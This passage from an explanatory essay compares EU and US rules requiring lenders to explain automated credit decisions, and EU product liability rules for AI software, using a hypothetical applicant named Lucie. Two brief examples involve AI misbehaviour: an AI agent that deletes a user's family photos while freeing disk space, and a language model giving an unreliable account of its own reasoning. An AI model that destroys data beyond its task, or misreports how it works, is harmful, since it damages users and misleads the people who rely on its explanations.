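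A Vienna court asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert's list included her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The other scores would let her check whether the explanation was accurate.

The Court of Justice ruled on February 27, 2025 that people in CK's position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A company must explain its calculation even if it is complex. It cannot satisfy this duty by handing over a complicated formula or describing every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The bank that showed Lucie all the layers of SmartCredit would fail this test. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

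A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. It also held that if the real assessment differed from the one CK had received, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference. The national court still had to decide the dispute (Court press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

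### Lucie's loan under both sets of rules

Suppose, for simplicity, that SmartCredit is a scorecard that adds up points for four factors. An applicant needs 620 points, and Lucie has 550. The bank also knows the average points of all applicants and of those who only just passed.

| Factor | Lucie | Applicants who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 130 | 182 | 185 |
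| Income | 140 | 150 | 205 |
| Existing debts | 150 | 155 | 160 |
| Length of residence | 130 | 135 | 140 |
| Total | 550 | 622 | 690 |

In the United States, the bank has 30 days from receiving Lucie's complete application to notify her of its decision. Under the CFPB's interpretation, it may select the reasons by either of two methods, or by any other that gives substantially similar results. The first compares Lucie with applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. Payment history is then the main reason, because she scores 52 points lower than they do on it and only 10 points lower on income. The second compares her with all applicants. Income is then the main reason, because she scores 65 points below average on it and 55 below on payment history.

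The two methods order the reasons differently because they make different comparisons. One explains why Lucie failed rather than just passing, and the other explains why she scored below the average applicant. A notice that gave both reasons would be accurate under either method. The bank would list them under "Principal Reason(s)" on the CFPB's sample form and would not have to mention any points.

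In the EU, the bank or the company that runs SmartCredit would first have to establish whether the GDPR treats the score as an automated decision. Under a 2023 ruling, it does if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to give someone a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. If a bank employee decides independently and gives the score little weight, Lucie may not have this right.

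If she does have it, she could learn what would have changed the result. Suppose an applicant with no late payments gets 210 points for payment history. If Lucie had made no late payments, she would have scored 630 and got the loan. If she had instead got the average number of points for income, she would have scored 615, and the bank would still have refused her. This is more useful than the US notice, which might list her income first even though raising it to the average would not have got her the loan.

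If SmartCredit were a neural network instead of a scorecard, the bank would have to look for the reasons by changing Lucie's data and rerunning the system. Either way, both sets of rules require more than London's evidence that a system works in general, but less than a full account of the calculation.

In the United States, a bank could not excuse itself by saying that it bought SmartCredit from another company, because the duty to give reasons falls on the lender. Under the CFPB's interpretation, the lender must explain its own decision, so passing on the key factors that lowered an applicant's credit score is not enough. Christian Debes, who runs a data analytics team, says of buyers in general that "I trusted the vendor" has never been a great defence, in Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?*

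### When a product causes damage

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets separate EU rules for people harmed by defective products. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect even if nobody there was careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, a date that reflects a correction published in May 2026. Member states must implement it in national law by December 9, 2026.

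Lucie could not use the directive to challenge the refusal of her loan. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. According to the preamble to the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), purely financial loss or discrimination does not by itself give rise to a claim. Only individuals count as injured persons, so the directive would not compensate a company such as Hugging Face for an attack on its servers.

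Suppose instead that Lucie buys an AI agent and asks it to free up space on her laptop. Her family photos disappear, she has no copies, and a specialist charges €900 to recover them. If she sues the manufacturer, she normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. The directive makes her case easier to prove in several steps.

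1. Lucie presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her instruction to the agent and a list of the missing files.
2. At her request, the court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, such as the agent's log and the results of tests. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can restrict who sees trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
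3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also does so if Lucie shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the loss.
4. Once Lucie has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if this is the kind of damage that such a defect typically causes.
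5. If the company has disclosed its evidence but Lucie still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, for instance because of technical complexity, the court presumes whichever she cannot prove. She must still show that it is likely.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also dispute that Lucie's difficulties are excessive.

According to the preamble, Lucie does not have to explain the agent's particular characteristics or how they make her case harder to prove. If a company tells the court that nobody can understand its system, it may therefore help her, because she can use the statement as evidence that proof is excessively difficult. Withholding evidence also becomes risky. OpenAI could limit what the investigators of the Hugging Face attack examined, but under the directive a court decides what a manufacturer must disclose.

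The directive allows one defence based on ignorance. A company is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The preamble sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company knew. A company that never looked for a defect therefore cannot use this defence if others could have found it. Software can remain under the company's control after the sale, for as long as the company is able to supply updates.

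Even if nobody understood the mechanism, this would not be enough for the defence. The company would have to show that nobody could have discovered the defect, and ordinary tests might reveal, long before anyone knows why, that the agent deletes photos. Member states may also keep existing laws that deny companies this defence, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies them.

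### Invented reasons

One objection to these duties is that they may lead companies to invent explanations. If a bank must send every rejected applicant an explanation, its staff will produce one whether or not they know the true reason. They could choose the most respectable factor on the list, or ask a language model for a plausible explanation, which may be no more reliable than Claude's account of how it adds. Lucie might then spend a year paying off debts that had nothing to do with the bank's refusal. If the bank had said it didn't know the reason, she would at least have known to ask someone else.

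CK's case shows that this worry is realistic, because the explanation she received did not fit the decision, whatever the cause of the mismatch. Debes predicts a similar problem with the EU's AI Act, which sets transparency rules for high-risk systems. He expects many organisations to respond at first with "compliance theater", producing documents that look thorough but don't help anyone understand or check the system.

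The law requires accurate reasons, so an invented reason breaks the rule. The CFPB noted in its withdrawn 2022 circular that lenders who use a simplified model to explain a complex one must be able to check that the simplification is accurate, and that this may be impossible for some models. In another withdrawn circular, the CFPB (2023) asked whether lenders who use AI could rely on the reasons in its sample forms even when those reasons were inaccurate. The CFPB's commentary on the forms, which the 2022 circular quotes, had already ruled this out, since a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason if it isn't the factor the lender actually used. In the EU, the words "actually applied" have much the same effect.

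A lender that can't find accurate reasons for its system's decisions would do better to use a different system than to invent reasons. Rudin's argument is most persuasive here. If the bank uses the scorecard, it can read the reasons for its decision about Lucie directly from the calculation, and there is no second model that might disagree with the first.

The reply works only if somebody checks the reasons. CK could see that something was wrong because the explanation contradicted the refusal. An invented reason that fitted the refusal would have been much harder to notice, and applicants cannot rerun a bank's system. The Vienna court warned that the right to an explanation would be useless if companies could supply incorrect information.

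Data protection authorities in the EU can demand all the information they need from a company, so they could test a sample of its explanations by changing the factors cited in each one and rerunning the system. If 5% of a lender's explanations were false and the test always detected them, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.
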